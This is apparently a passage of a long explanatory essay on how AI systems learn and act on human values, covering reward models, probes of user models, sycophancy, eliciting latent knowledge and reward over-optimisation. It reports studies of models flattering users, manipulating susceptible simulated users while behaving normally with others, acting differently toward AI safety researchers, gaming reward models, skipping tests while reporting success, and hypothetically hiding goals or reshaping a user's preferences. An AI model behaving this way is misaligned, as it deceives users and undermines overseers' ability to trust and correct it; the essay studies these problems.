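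In the table, her belief about skipped tests is always 0, so her feedback shows that the feature is worth 3 to her but is consistent with any weight for a skipped test. The second attempt is therefore worth 3 plus an unknown number. This is still better than the ordinary reward model, which would confidently set that number to zero, because the developers now know what they have to find out.

The ambiguity is less obvious when she is suspicious. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that any finished feature involved a skipped test, she values a finished feature at 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 2. Someone who values the feature at 2 and doesn't care about tests would give the same feedback, and so would someone who values the feature at 1 and likes skipped tests, valuing them at +5.

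Developers can recover the evaluator's values when no such alternatives remain. Lang and Forré then call the belief model complete, meaning that any two sets of values that would produce the same feedback also agree about the worth of everything the system might actually do. One more kind of case would rule out the alternatives for the skipped test. Suppose the system includes the full log on another attempt, so the evaluator can see that it built the feature but skipped a test. She prefers this attempt to the honest report of failure only 12% of the time, which puts the attempt's worth at −2. Since the feature is worth +3, a skipped test must be worth −5. The developers can then correct the score of the earlier attempt, even though she approved of it and never learned what had happened. Lang and Forré work through a similar case, in which an evaluator doesn't notice a security flaw in a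 piece of code.

The correction relies on her applying the same values to a skipped test whether or not she sees it. It also relies on a good model of what she believed, which can't be inferred from her feedback alone, just as the two women's refusals of the flu vaccine didn't show which of them dreaded the flu. Developers do know what was on her screen, which is strong evidence of what she believed. Lang and Forré also show that the belief model can be broader than the true one, as long as it covers every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large pretrained AI models, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test this.

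The SimpleToM results give some reason for optimism about the suggestion. Language models nearly always worked out what the characters in the stories knew, and here they wouldn't also have to predict an action, because the evaluator has already given her feedback. But those stories were two sentences long, and working out what a tired evaluator noticed in 3,000 lines of code is much harder.

Evaluators can also be wrong about what a system will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers evaluators who compare the first parts of two routes. An evaluator may prefer the route that a perfect agent would finish best, even though the actual agent will make mistakes on it. In an experiment, when researchers changed participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities, the participants' preferences between its actions changed too, though their values presumably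 stayed the same.

### A person's values or a group's verdicts?

An ordinary reward model summarises a group's verdicts. It predicts a typical evaluator fairly well and generalises to replies that nobody has judged. But it can rank a given pair of replies in an order that most of the group would reject, and it learns the group's mistakes along with its values.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that even one person's preferences aren't enough to represent her values. People construct preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose. A single number leaves out the reasons, as it did for Miriam's vaccination, and implies that any two replies are comparable. An evaluator might think reply A is more useful and reply B is kinder, and see no common scale for ranking them. She still has to pick one, and the reward model is then trained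 on her pick as evidence of how good the replies are.

The network may still represent something like people's reasons internally, since it needs some general basis for scoring unfamiliar replies. Eldagla and colleagues looked for this by comparing the shared part of their model with 11 named concepts, including helpfulness, confidence and formatting. Seven matched slightly better than chance, with similarities of roughly 0.03 to 0.08 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers had located each concept using example texts written by a language model. When a second model wrote the texts, the concept of repetition pointed the opposite way. This is weak evidence that the network represents any of these concepts as a value.

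A reward model would be closer to a model of a person if it had separate weights for each evaluator and modelled what each evaluator believes. So far, separate weights have shown little benefit on real chat comparisons, and modelling beliefs has only been proposed. Suppose the evaluators who preferred reply A learned that its tax rate was wrong. Many would change their minds because they want the friend to have accurate figures, but the reward model would keep scoring A higher until somebody collected new comparisons and retrained it.

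## What assistants learn about their users and evaluators

An assistant may work out who its evaluators are and what they like, even though nobody asks it to, because training rewards it for winning their approval.

### Why training favours a model of the judge

Suppose users often say something false, and 70% of evaluators prefer a reply that agrees, while the rest prefer a correction. An assistant that always agrees wins approval 70% of the time. If it could infer each evaluator's preference from the conversation with 90% accuracy and reply accordingly, it would win approval 90% of the time. Training would then reward it for noticing clues to that preference, such as "please don't try to change my mind". But if the clues let it guess correctly only 65% of the time, it does better to ignore them and agree with everyone. So training can produce either a model of the individual or a general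 habit of agreeing, depending on how much conversations reveal about each person's preference.

Evaluators often stand in for an assistant's users. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much evaluators in three preference datasets favour agreement. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote between chatbots, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Some of this preference for agreement is harmless, because it was often strongest where the user was right.

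The evaluators also preferred agreement more strongly when the user seemed unwilling to hear a different view. An assistant trained on these choices could therefore gain by agreeing more with people who don't want to be contradicted.

AI judges can add to the pressure to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write marking instructions for 20 admirable values, chosen because they seemed likely to reward flattery. The instructions for "supportiveness" penalised replies that challenged the user's position. A small model trained to satisfy such judges agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the judges put the opposite of each value first. The effect was small, and it went in both directions when the researchers picked 20 values at random.

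### Reading a user model with a probe

When a language model reads a conversation, each layer turns the text into a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to these numbers to predict something, such as whether the user is elderly. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. With activations of 2, −1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.8, 0.4 and −1, the total is 0.7, and 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.7)) gives a 67% probability that the user is elderly. Researchers choose the weights that work best on conversations where they know the answer, then test the probe on other conversations.

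In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot. They had no real conversations labelled with these details, so they used language models to play users with given attributes. After each conversation they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and read the activations at its end. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute.

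In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out that the chatbot models its users. Garg trained a classifier using only the text of the same conversations, represented as counts of short sequences, and it was right 92% to 98% of the time. The role-played users' wording revealed what the classifier had to predict, so a probe could do well even if the chatbot had drawn no conclusions about the users.

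Chen and colleagues also changed the activations, which is more informative. They pushed the activations in the direction the probes associated with, say, low or high socioeconomic status, then asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. GPT-4 compared the two answers to each question and matched them to the right setting 93% to 100% of the time. In one case, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's status to low.

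The question hadn't changed, so the altered activations must have changed the answer. But altering them might make the chatbot write about cheap travel without changing any estimate of who the user is.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, came closer to isolating that estimate. They had three open models read tens of thousands of texts, including real chats, and asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user. They then learned to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers that would make a copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation give the same answers when they were inserted into it. Editing these numbers changed 78% of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave about a chosen attribute, compared with 21% for shifting the ordinary activations and 13% for a random shift. But the edits also changed 37% of the answers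 about other attributes. In one model, changing the user's inferred intentions also changed how often it refused harmful requests.

Holmov and colleagues measured how the models represented users, but not whether those representations were accurate. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) show how such representations can be wrong. They wrote conversations in which, for example, a user introduces himself as a man and then asks about clothing design. The models they tested sometimes came to represent such a user as a woman. Shifting the models' activations towards the stated identity largely corrected the error.

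Artificial conversations may also mislead researchers about ordinary ones. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on messages in which users stated their attributes. The probes scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar messages, but only about 0.4 on the beliefs that models formed in natural conversation.

Most of the attributes in this research are demographic and reveal little about a person's values. If an assistant inferred that the friend with the job offer is a middle-aged woman with a degree, it still wouldn't know that she puts her parents above a doubled salary. One of the 13 attributes on Holmov's list, whether the user wants the truth or confirmation, matters more for approval.

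### When a readable fact goes unused

A probe can find information in a network even if that information doesn't affect the network's answers. Similarly, someone could work out from a bank's records that a customer is vegetarian, though the bank never uses that fact.

In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes identified from the activations whether a message was signed with a man's or a woman's name up to 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but the name made no difference to the replies. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), the models' internal estimates of a user's expertise varied with race and gender, while the reading level of the models' answers largely didn't. Socioeconomic status affected both the estimates and the reading level.

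Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it and seeing what changes. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user hinted at their race, gender or age, and then asked for five film recommendations. In some conditions, the more the hints changed the activations, the more they changed the recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. The correlation was weak where the hints didn't affect the recommendations. Removing the direction for the hinted attribute from the activations could suppress the effect, often better than telling the model to ignore demographics, though it didn't work equally well for every model and attribute.

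### Telling people what they want to hear

Sycophancy means telling people what they are likely to approve of when something else would be more accurate or useful. It is the main behavioural evidence that assistants learn what pleases people. In one of the first controlled studies, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues had models read an invented user's biography before answering a political question. The larger models especially tended to give the answer such a user would favour. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The assistants praised an argument more if the user said he liked it, and they often gave up a correct answer when he questioned it.

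In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it, because the model had started flattering users. OpenAI later attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Measuring sycophancy takes more than counting how often a model agrees, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages containing claims that a model shouldn't simply endorse, such as false or disputed ones, and had a language model judge the replies. The judge matched human verdicts about 92% of the time. Across 14 models, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Two of the models, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2, have since been replaced, but the range shows that training on human approval doesn't inevitably produce heavy sycophancy.

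### A habit of agreeing, or a model of the individual?

An assistant could behave this way without modelling the user, by going along with whatever a message contains. A habit of flattering everyone would be enough to explain the GPT-4o episode, for example. To test whether an assistant is responding to the user or only to the message, researchers have to keep the message the same and change only who seems to be sending it.

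Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with invented users. Each message came from a particular persona, and the models saw different material before it.

| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Profile of the same user | +7.0 points |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| Long conversation with this or another user, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
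| Long conversation about science and coding | −1.5 points |
| Profile of the same user, then the conversation about science and coding | +2.4 points |

The matching profile raised the rate of agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 and 21.4 points. A general habit of agreeing shouldn't depend on whose profile a model reads. But personal conversation also raised the rate, even when it came from somebody else, so part of the effect seems to come from a sociable context. The matching profile may also have made the claim more believable. If a man's profile says he has restored boats for years, a model might give more weight to his claim about varnish because of his experience rather than to please him.

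*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles to more agreement, though not in every model. One exception was Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it wrote poor profiles. In *PersistBench* (2026), models echoed strong opinions from a user's stored profile even when the question was factual and nobody was pressing them to agree.

The user's attitude also matters. Among Bhattacharjee's messages without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of those from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those from users who seemed open to it. The evaluators' choices would reward this pattern. It requires some sensitivity to the person, but perhaps only to the tone of one message.

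In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested more directly whether training can teach a model to treat people differently. They trained models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulative or harmful replies. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. A general habit can't explain why the same model treated the two groups differently. It may have relied on a few telltale phrases, and real people might be harder to sort than simulated ones. The result is still worrying for developers, because a test that samples ordinary users could easily miss the behaviour.

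In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found that assistants can become harsher after learning about a user. An assistant that merely liked to agree would never do this either. They gave five Claude models a tool for keeping notes between sessions. In some first sessions, the user described a painful event, such as the death of a pet, and asked for kindness. In others, the user complained that careless praise had let errors through. Each model wrote its own notes, then judged the user's work in a new session.

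| Notes came from | What the researchers measured | Model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request for kindness | Prefers the user's poem, though it is the weaker one | Sonnet 5 | 53% | 84% |
| A request for kindness | Misses an error in the user's mathematics | Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 29% |
| A complaint about careless praise | Finds flaws in the user's sound argument | Opus 4.7 | 1% | 60% |
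| A complaint about careless praise | Prefers the user's poem, which is the stronger one | Opus 4.7 | 55% | 24% |

These models become more lenient or more critical based on their inferences about what a user wants, but those inferences are poor. Someone who wants comfort after losing a pet hasn't asked for lenient marking, and someone who wants her mistakes pointed out doesn't want invented ones. As in the Deep Value Benchmark, the models generalised from what a person had said without identifying the value behind it, which here may have been a wish for help suited to the situation.

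The notes don't prove that the models were predicting approval, because many notes contained rules for how the assistant should evaluate the user's work. These rules appeared in about 48% of the notes on kindness and 92% of those on careless praise. A model that follows such a rule may be following an instruction without predicting how the user will react. However, the model came up with the rule itself, from a conversation in which no one had asked for one. The experiments used scripted users, and each model wrote only ten notes of each kind.

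Models also react to particular people they recognise. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told models they were talking to one of 280 real or invented people. Models reacted most strongly to AI safety researchers. When Claude Sonnet 5 was told it was talking to Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character, it became five percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said. Of 24 models compared, 22 reported lower confidence to her than to ordinary users, and most graded answers more harshly. Invented colleagues at the same company produced weaker and less consistent changes, so her employer doesn't fully explain the effect.

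A model may have learned that such researchers value modesty and strict standards, or it may only associate their names with texts in which AI systems express doubts about themselves. The effects are not flattery in the usual sense, and they were small for most people. In GLM-5.2, Askell ranked only 45th.

The experiments suggest that a habit of agreeing is not the whole explanation. They are much weaker evidence that assistants model one person's values in detail, since assistants could produce most of the results by sorting users into rough types, such as "wants comfort" or "hates being contradicted". A sharper test would show a model two users' earlier conversations and then have both users make the same false claim. In the earlier conversations, one user would have thanked people for correcting her and the other would have sulked when corrected, but neither would have said how she wanted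 the assistant to behave. If the model agreed less with the first user, researchers could use something like Holmov's method to edit its internal estimate of whether the user wants truth or confirmation, and see whether the difference disappeared.

### The truth, or what an evaluator would believe

Sonnet 4.6 missed more of the mathematical errors after reading its notes. It may have checked less carefully, or it may have noticed the errors and not reported them, and its replies alone don't show which. Research on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a system to report what it knows, addresses the more general problem. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and distinguished a system that answers questions truthfully from one that gives the answer a human evaluator would believe.

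The software-writing system from the last section sometimes skips a test. Its developers train it to answer "Did you run every test?" and reward it when its answer matches the evaluator's.

| Case | What happened | What the evaluator sees | Truthful answer | What the evaluator would believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Ran every test | A short, complete log | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Skipped a test | A short, complete log | No | No |
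| After training | Skipped a test | A log too long to check, which ends in "success" | No | Yes |

In both training cases the truthful answer and the predicted belief are the same, so a system could learn to give either and earn the same reward. They differ only in the last case, where the evaluator can't check the answer and most needs a truthful one.

Training may even favour a system that perfectly predicts what evaluators believe over one that always tells the truth. Suppose evaluators answer 1,000 training questions and get 20 wrong. The truthful system matches 980 of their answers, while the other matches all 1,000. Developers could remove this difference by removing the 20 mistakes, but they would have to find them first.

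A language model may already have learned much of what it needs to predict an evaluator's beliefs. It was trained on an enormous amount of text about what people notice and overlook, and training on human approval further encourages it to learn this. Researchers have also found models reasoning during tests about how they are scored. Predicting the evaluator's belief might seem harder to learn than predicting what happened, because it also requires a model of the evaluator, but if the language model already has one, training only has to make use of it.

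Garg re-examined probes that Marks and Tegmark had trained in 2023 to tell whether a language model was reading a true or a false statement. These held up much better than the probes for age and education. A text-only classifier that Garg trained on statements about cities did no better than chance on negated statements about Spanish translations, while the published probes were right at least 96% of the time. So the models do represent something close to truth that the classifier couldn't detect from the wording alone.

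However, a probe that detects what a well-informed person would believe would score just as well as one that detects the truth, because such a person would also believe the true statements about cities and translations and reject the false ones. To tell the two probes apart, researchers need cases where the model encodes the correct answer and people reliably get it wrong. They can create some by planting software bugs that reviewers tend to miss. But they can only plant bugs they understand, and the method would have to work on problems that the system can solve but no person understands.

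## From predicting what people want to acting on it

A con artist who preys on lonely pensioners has to understand them well, just as the recruiter understood how much the friend cared about her parents. Teaching him more about pensioners would only make him better at taking their savings. An AI system could likewise predict people perfectly without acting on their wishes, so its developers would still have to get it to do that.

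### Understanding without caring

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is being moved by it. Training a system to predict people encourages cognitive empathy, because a system that can't tell a man is grieving will mispredict what he does next. But feeling sorry for him wouldn't improve its predictions. Some AI researchers have therefore suggested finding out how the brain produces affective empathy and building a version of it into AI systems.

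AI safety researchers argued about this gap long before modern language models existed. Bill Hibbard proposed that machines should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then pursue human happiness. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent machine built this way might fill the universe with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard thought no such machine could be so easily fooled. Yudkowsky's point was that the machine would pursue whatever its training had made it value, even if it knew that its makers had meant something else.

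People now disagree about how much language models change this. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the real problem was communicating a category like "good", which no set of examples fully conveys. Language models have been surprisingly good at learning such categories, and some people find this reassuring. Others reply that the main worry was always a system that can predict what we want but isn't motivated to act on it. Much depends on timing. If a system came to understand "good" only once it was too powerful to correct, it would be too late to make use of that understanding. But a language model learns a lot about what people mean by the word before its developers train it to act as an assistant, so they can at least try to build on that.

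### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the AI researcher John Wentworth described how a system might end up acting on human values without any special safety method. He starts with an imaginary simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, so it must contain their values, but nobody could identify them in it. Developers would have to find the values before they could make them a system's goal.

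The same is true of trees in a simulation of every molecule in a forest. Yet real neural networks often contain a single neuron, or a simple pattern of activity, that responds to trees. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps whatever matters at a distance and drops details such as the exact pattern of the bark. Networks can't keep track of every molecule, so they rely on such summaries. He expected human values to be a similar summary of people, and gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would represent them in a simple way.

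Developers then train the system on human judgements, which are only a rough guide to human values. Wentworth hopes that the system will score well by using the model of human values it already has. But it could score even better by predicting the judgements, mistakes included, just as a system that predicts what evaluators believe can match more of their answers than one that answers truthfully. Training on a small, noisy dataset might not favour predicting the judgements over using the model of values, but training on a million judgements probably would.

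The data therefore have to lead the system to human values without letting it learn how the evaluators go wrong. Wentworth accepts that such data may not exist. He gives this path only a 10–20% chance of success even if the system has a simple representation of human values, and about 10% overall. He thinks the most likely failure is a system that only appears to do what people want, because developers keep the versions that look right. One commenter was more worried that a system would develop a goal of its own during training and hide that goal until it was powerful enough to act on it.

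Wentworth later said he was more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that values themselves are. The evidence from inside reward models is also thin so far, since Eldagla and colleagues found only faint matches with concepts such as helpfulness. Even if human values in general are natural abstractions, a summary of what people have in common could leave out what makes one person different from another, just as the concept "tree" leaves out the details of a particular tree's bark. It might omit, for example, the friend's willingness to give up a doubled salary for her parents.

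Later proposals depend less on luck. *Wentworth's scheme of alignment by default is not the only scheme* suggests that a system might become partly aligned by default, and that developers could then add safeguards, such as making it accept correction and limiting its side effects. Another proposal would have a language model learn the effects of people's values, including their emotional reactions, the feedback they give and the situations they consider ideal. Predicting these effects requires knowing about much more than values, so the proposer would use measurements of brain activity to separate the values from the rest. The proposer has outlined this research project but hasn't tested it.

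### A predictor with no part labelled "values"

Charlie Steiner, who also works on alignment, doubts that training for prediction would produce a part that developers could label "values". When people explain each other's behaviour by what they care about, they use a level of description between biology and population statistics. Rewarding a system only for accuracy does not require it to stay at that level. With enough data and computing power, it might predict the friend's decision from the state of her brain cells. A system that forecasts how many people will leave her town might use only their ages and the price of housing. Neither prediction would depend on the idea that she cares about her parents.

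Wentworth and Steiner disagree less than it seems. Wentworth is thinking of networks too small to do without summaries, while Steiner asks what happens as that limit on size disappears. The summaries might therefore exist in today's systems and become harder to find in more powerful ones.

One commenter said he would be happy with a lower-level description of his values, such as one in terms of cells, if a system found a good way to express them like that. Steiner answered that the level of description matters in new situations. Today, "she wants to be healthy" and "she wants her organs to stay in this condition" lead to the same medical advice. But if surgeons could replace most of her body with machinery, someone who wanted to be healthy might agree, while someone who wanted to keep her organs would refuse.

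Developers might be able to draw the values out through the system's answers instead of finding them inside it. An early language model, GPT-2, learned only to predict the next word, but if someone typed "Q: What year was the Magna Carta signed? A:", the most likely continuation was the answer. A model that had learned about human values as a by-product of prediction might answer questions about them in the same way. The commenter also suggested that, in ambiguous cases, the system could list every reasonable interpretation of what a person has said, invent examples on which the interpretations disagree, and ask her about those. For the woman above, it would ask about the surgery.

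This seems promising for everyday matters. Steiner objects that people give contradictory and poorly considered answers about remote possibilities, and that people who agree on all the ordinary cases can disagree widely on the strange ones. Armstrong had a similar worry about people's judgements outside typical situations. Using the model's answers as a goal is also risky. A model can be right about nearly everything people ask it and still be badly wrong about a few unusual plans, and a system that searches for the plan with the most favourable answer may find one of those.

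### When the predictor becomes the target

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this happens. A system writes three kinds of answer, and a reward model scores them. The score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone.

| Kind of answer | How often the system writes it | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Score |
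|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Overrated | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

If we draw two answers of different kinds at random, the reward model scores the better one higher 92% of the time, because the overrated kind rarely comes up. Most real reward models do worse. Now suppose the system writes several answers to each question and sends the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n.

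| Answers written | Chance of sending the overrated kind | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 45% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Searching among a few answers helps, because the system usually finds a good one to send instead of a mediocre one. With 19 or more answers, the result is worse than sending the first one it wrote. The score keeps rising throughout, so developers who watched only the score would think the system was steadily improving. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

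A decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them perfectly, and no amount of searching does harm. The danger comes from errors that favour particular kinds of answer, because the search will find those answers.

### Measured over-optimisation

Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known early measurements of it in 2022. Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead and trained other reward models, the proxies, to predict its scores. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes the main limitation, that "quality" in this study meant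 the score of another reward model.

A recent study asks how far more human data would help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a formula for the largest true improvement that optimisation can achieve:

improvement ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. K measures how far optimisation has moved the system's outputs from the original ones. For best-of-n, K is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.6 for 4 answers and 8.0 for 8,192. Once K exceeds log M, the comparisons contain too little information for further improvement, and more optimisation only risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

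Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the limit by only about 40% if the formula held exactly. In experiments over that range, the predicted curve fitted the best true score with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues again used a large reward model instead of people. They only selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written, so they haven't shown that the formula holds when developers retrain the model.

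Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, did retrain models. The reward came from a weaker AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, which checked each answer against a written list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the models' answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Many criteria were general, such as "well-organized", and a model can meet these on every question by opening with a tidy summary, whatever the content.

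The stronger judge makes mistakes too, but being too harsh by a constant amount couldn't make the scores rise and then fall. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that its errors might have changed as the answers changed. They also tried ignoring a random part of the list of criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always work. With about half the criteria ignored, the fall on science questions shrank only from 21.5 points to 16.4.

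When questions have known answers, researchers can check a model's accuracy without a second judge. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, its reward rose while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. In a larger test of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered wrong. Its answers had become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

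Developers can limit over-optimisation by stopping training early, restricting how far the system moves from its starting point, or collecting new human judgements on its latest outputs and retraining the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Flattery in AI assistants is a familiar example of over-optimisation, because evaluators tend to overrate replies that agree with them.

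### Mistaken preferences

Even if a system predicts people accurately and we have prevented over-optimisation, it still has to know which of a person's preferences to act on. De Font-Reaulx raises the case of someone who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. Suppose the enjoyment is worth +2 to him, serious illness is worth −30, and he thinks smoking raises his risk of illness from 10% to 11%. Smoking is then worth 2 − 0.3 = +1.7 to him. If it really raises the risk to 25%, it is worth 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 by his own values.

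Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, warns that alignment can mean different things depending on whether an AI follows a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. If the smoker asks an assistant to order cigarettes, it would order them if it followed his instructions or his revealed preferences, the ones his choices show. It would refuse if it followed his ideal preferences, the ones he would have if he were well informed. Better prediction doesn't settle which preferences to follow, since a perfect predictor would know both what he wants now and what he would want if he knew the risk.

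The assistant could tell him about the risk. That is probably right in his case, and if he believes the assistant, the conflict goes away. But another smoker may already know the risk and care less about a long life. Like the two women who refused the flu vaccine, the two men behave identically until someone tells them the facts. An assistant that refused to order the second man's cigarettes on health grounds would be overruling his values by wrongly treating his choice as a mistake.

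### Preferences that change along the way

Informed preferences are a good target if a person has a settled set of values and is wrong only about the facts. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people aren't like this. They describe preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to broad values, and these can conflict. Preferences also change with age, hunger and circumstances, and people often form them while choosing. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the numbers mean the same. After a difficult choice between options they feel unsure about, they tend to like the one they picked more than they did before.

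An AI system that someone talks to every day will influence this process whether or not its developers intend it to. Suppose the friend's assistant aims to make her as satisfied as possible a year from now. If it helps her stay near her parents, she will rate her life at 7 out of 10. If it spends months encouraging her to think of her parents as a burden, she will move, enjoy the money and rate her life at 9. The assistant would predict both outcomes correctly and choose the second. As *Constructive Alignment* points out, a test of whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects them from one that has changed what they want.

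An assistant shouldn't protect a person's present preferences from all change. Tan and colleagues note that people sometimes change what they value on purpose, for example by practising an art form to appreciate it better. People also get used to oppressive circumstances and stop wanting what they can't have, and an assistant that preserved those preferences would not be helping them.

Kanwal and Tran conclude that alignment should mean governing how AI systems influence people's preferences over time. Any changes should rest on accurate beliefs, be free of manipulation, and be ones that people would endorse on reflection. These conditions are sensible, but applying them requires deciding which influences are legitimate. The assistant could truthfully tell the friend that caring for a sick parent exhausts many people, and she might want to know that. Whether telling her is advice or the start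 of a campaign to influence her depends on why the assistant does it and how often.

### Norms instead of preferences

Tan and colleagues think these difficulties show that preferences are the wrong target. Preferences can be incomplete, change over time or be morally unacceptable. Tan and colleagues would align each AI system with standards suited to its role, just as we expect doctors and teachers to meet the standards of their professions. The people affected by a system would negotiate these standards.

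The standard for a general-purpose assistant is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or carry a preference over from one part of her life to another without good reason. When a choice is hard because the options may not be comparable, it helps her understand them and leaves the decision to her. It respects the values behind her requests, lets those values change without manipulating them, and takes other people's interests into account. With the friend, it might ask whether she has noticed that the firm doesn't allow working from home and then let her think, rather than calculate that moving is worth −1 to her and steer her towards staying.

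Developers may already be doing something like this. When an evaluator picks the more helpful or less harmful of two replies, she is usually judging how well they meet a standard, and may not care personally which one the user gets. Tan and colleagues therefore treat her choices as evidence of what good assistance is. This affects how developers should combine different evaluators' choices. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a system that writes stories copied from copyrighted books. A majority vote would favour building it, but a fair agreement might give the copyright holders a veto.

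Other writers have taken up the criticism. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) blames the habit of treating preferences as values on the theory of revealed preference, which economists use to infer what people want from what they choose. *Position* (2026) goes further, arguing that even coherent preferences that a whole community accepts often lead to social dysfunction, so AI systems shouldn't follow the combined preferences of humanity.

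### In defence of preferences

Preferences work well enough for many tasks. Tan and colleagues accept that people buying groceries or planning a trip are usually willing to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort, so a single score can represent what they want. If a system with a limited task learns a slightly wrong score, it does limited damage. They also consider informed preferences a partial solution when people are mistaken only about facts, as the first smoker is.

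There is also a mathematical argument for combining everyone's preferences, which John Harsanyi published in 1955. Assume that each person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, that the system's preferences do too, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Harsanyi proved that the system must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

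U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Ranking outcomes in some other way means giving up one of the theorem's assumptions. Tan and colleagues are willing to do this, because they don't think rational people need complete preferences. The theorem also requires everyone to have the same beliefs, which real people don't. Two neighbours may both want to take a dispute over a fence to court because each is sure of winning. They agree on what to do, but one of them is wrong, so it isn't obvious that a system should respect their agreement.

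A more practical defence is that someone has to decide what the norms are. If a company writes them, it may present its own preferences as the ideal of a good assistant, and a user who disagrees has weaker grounds for complaint than if the company had promised a system that does what she wants. Tan and colleagues would answer that this is why the people affected should negotiate the norms, but they leave open how millions of users could do that.

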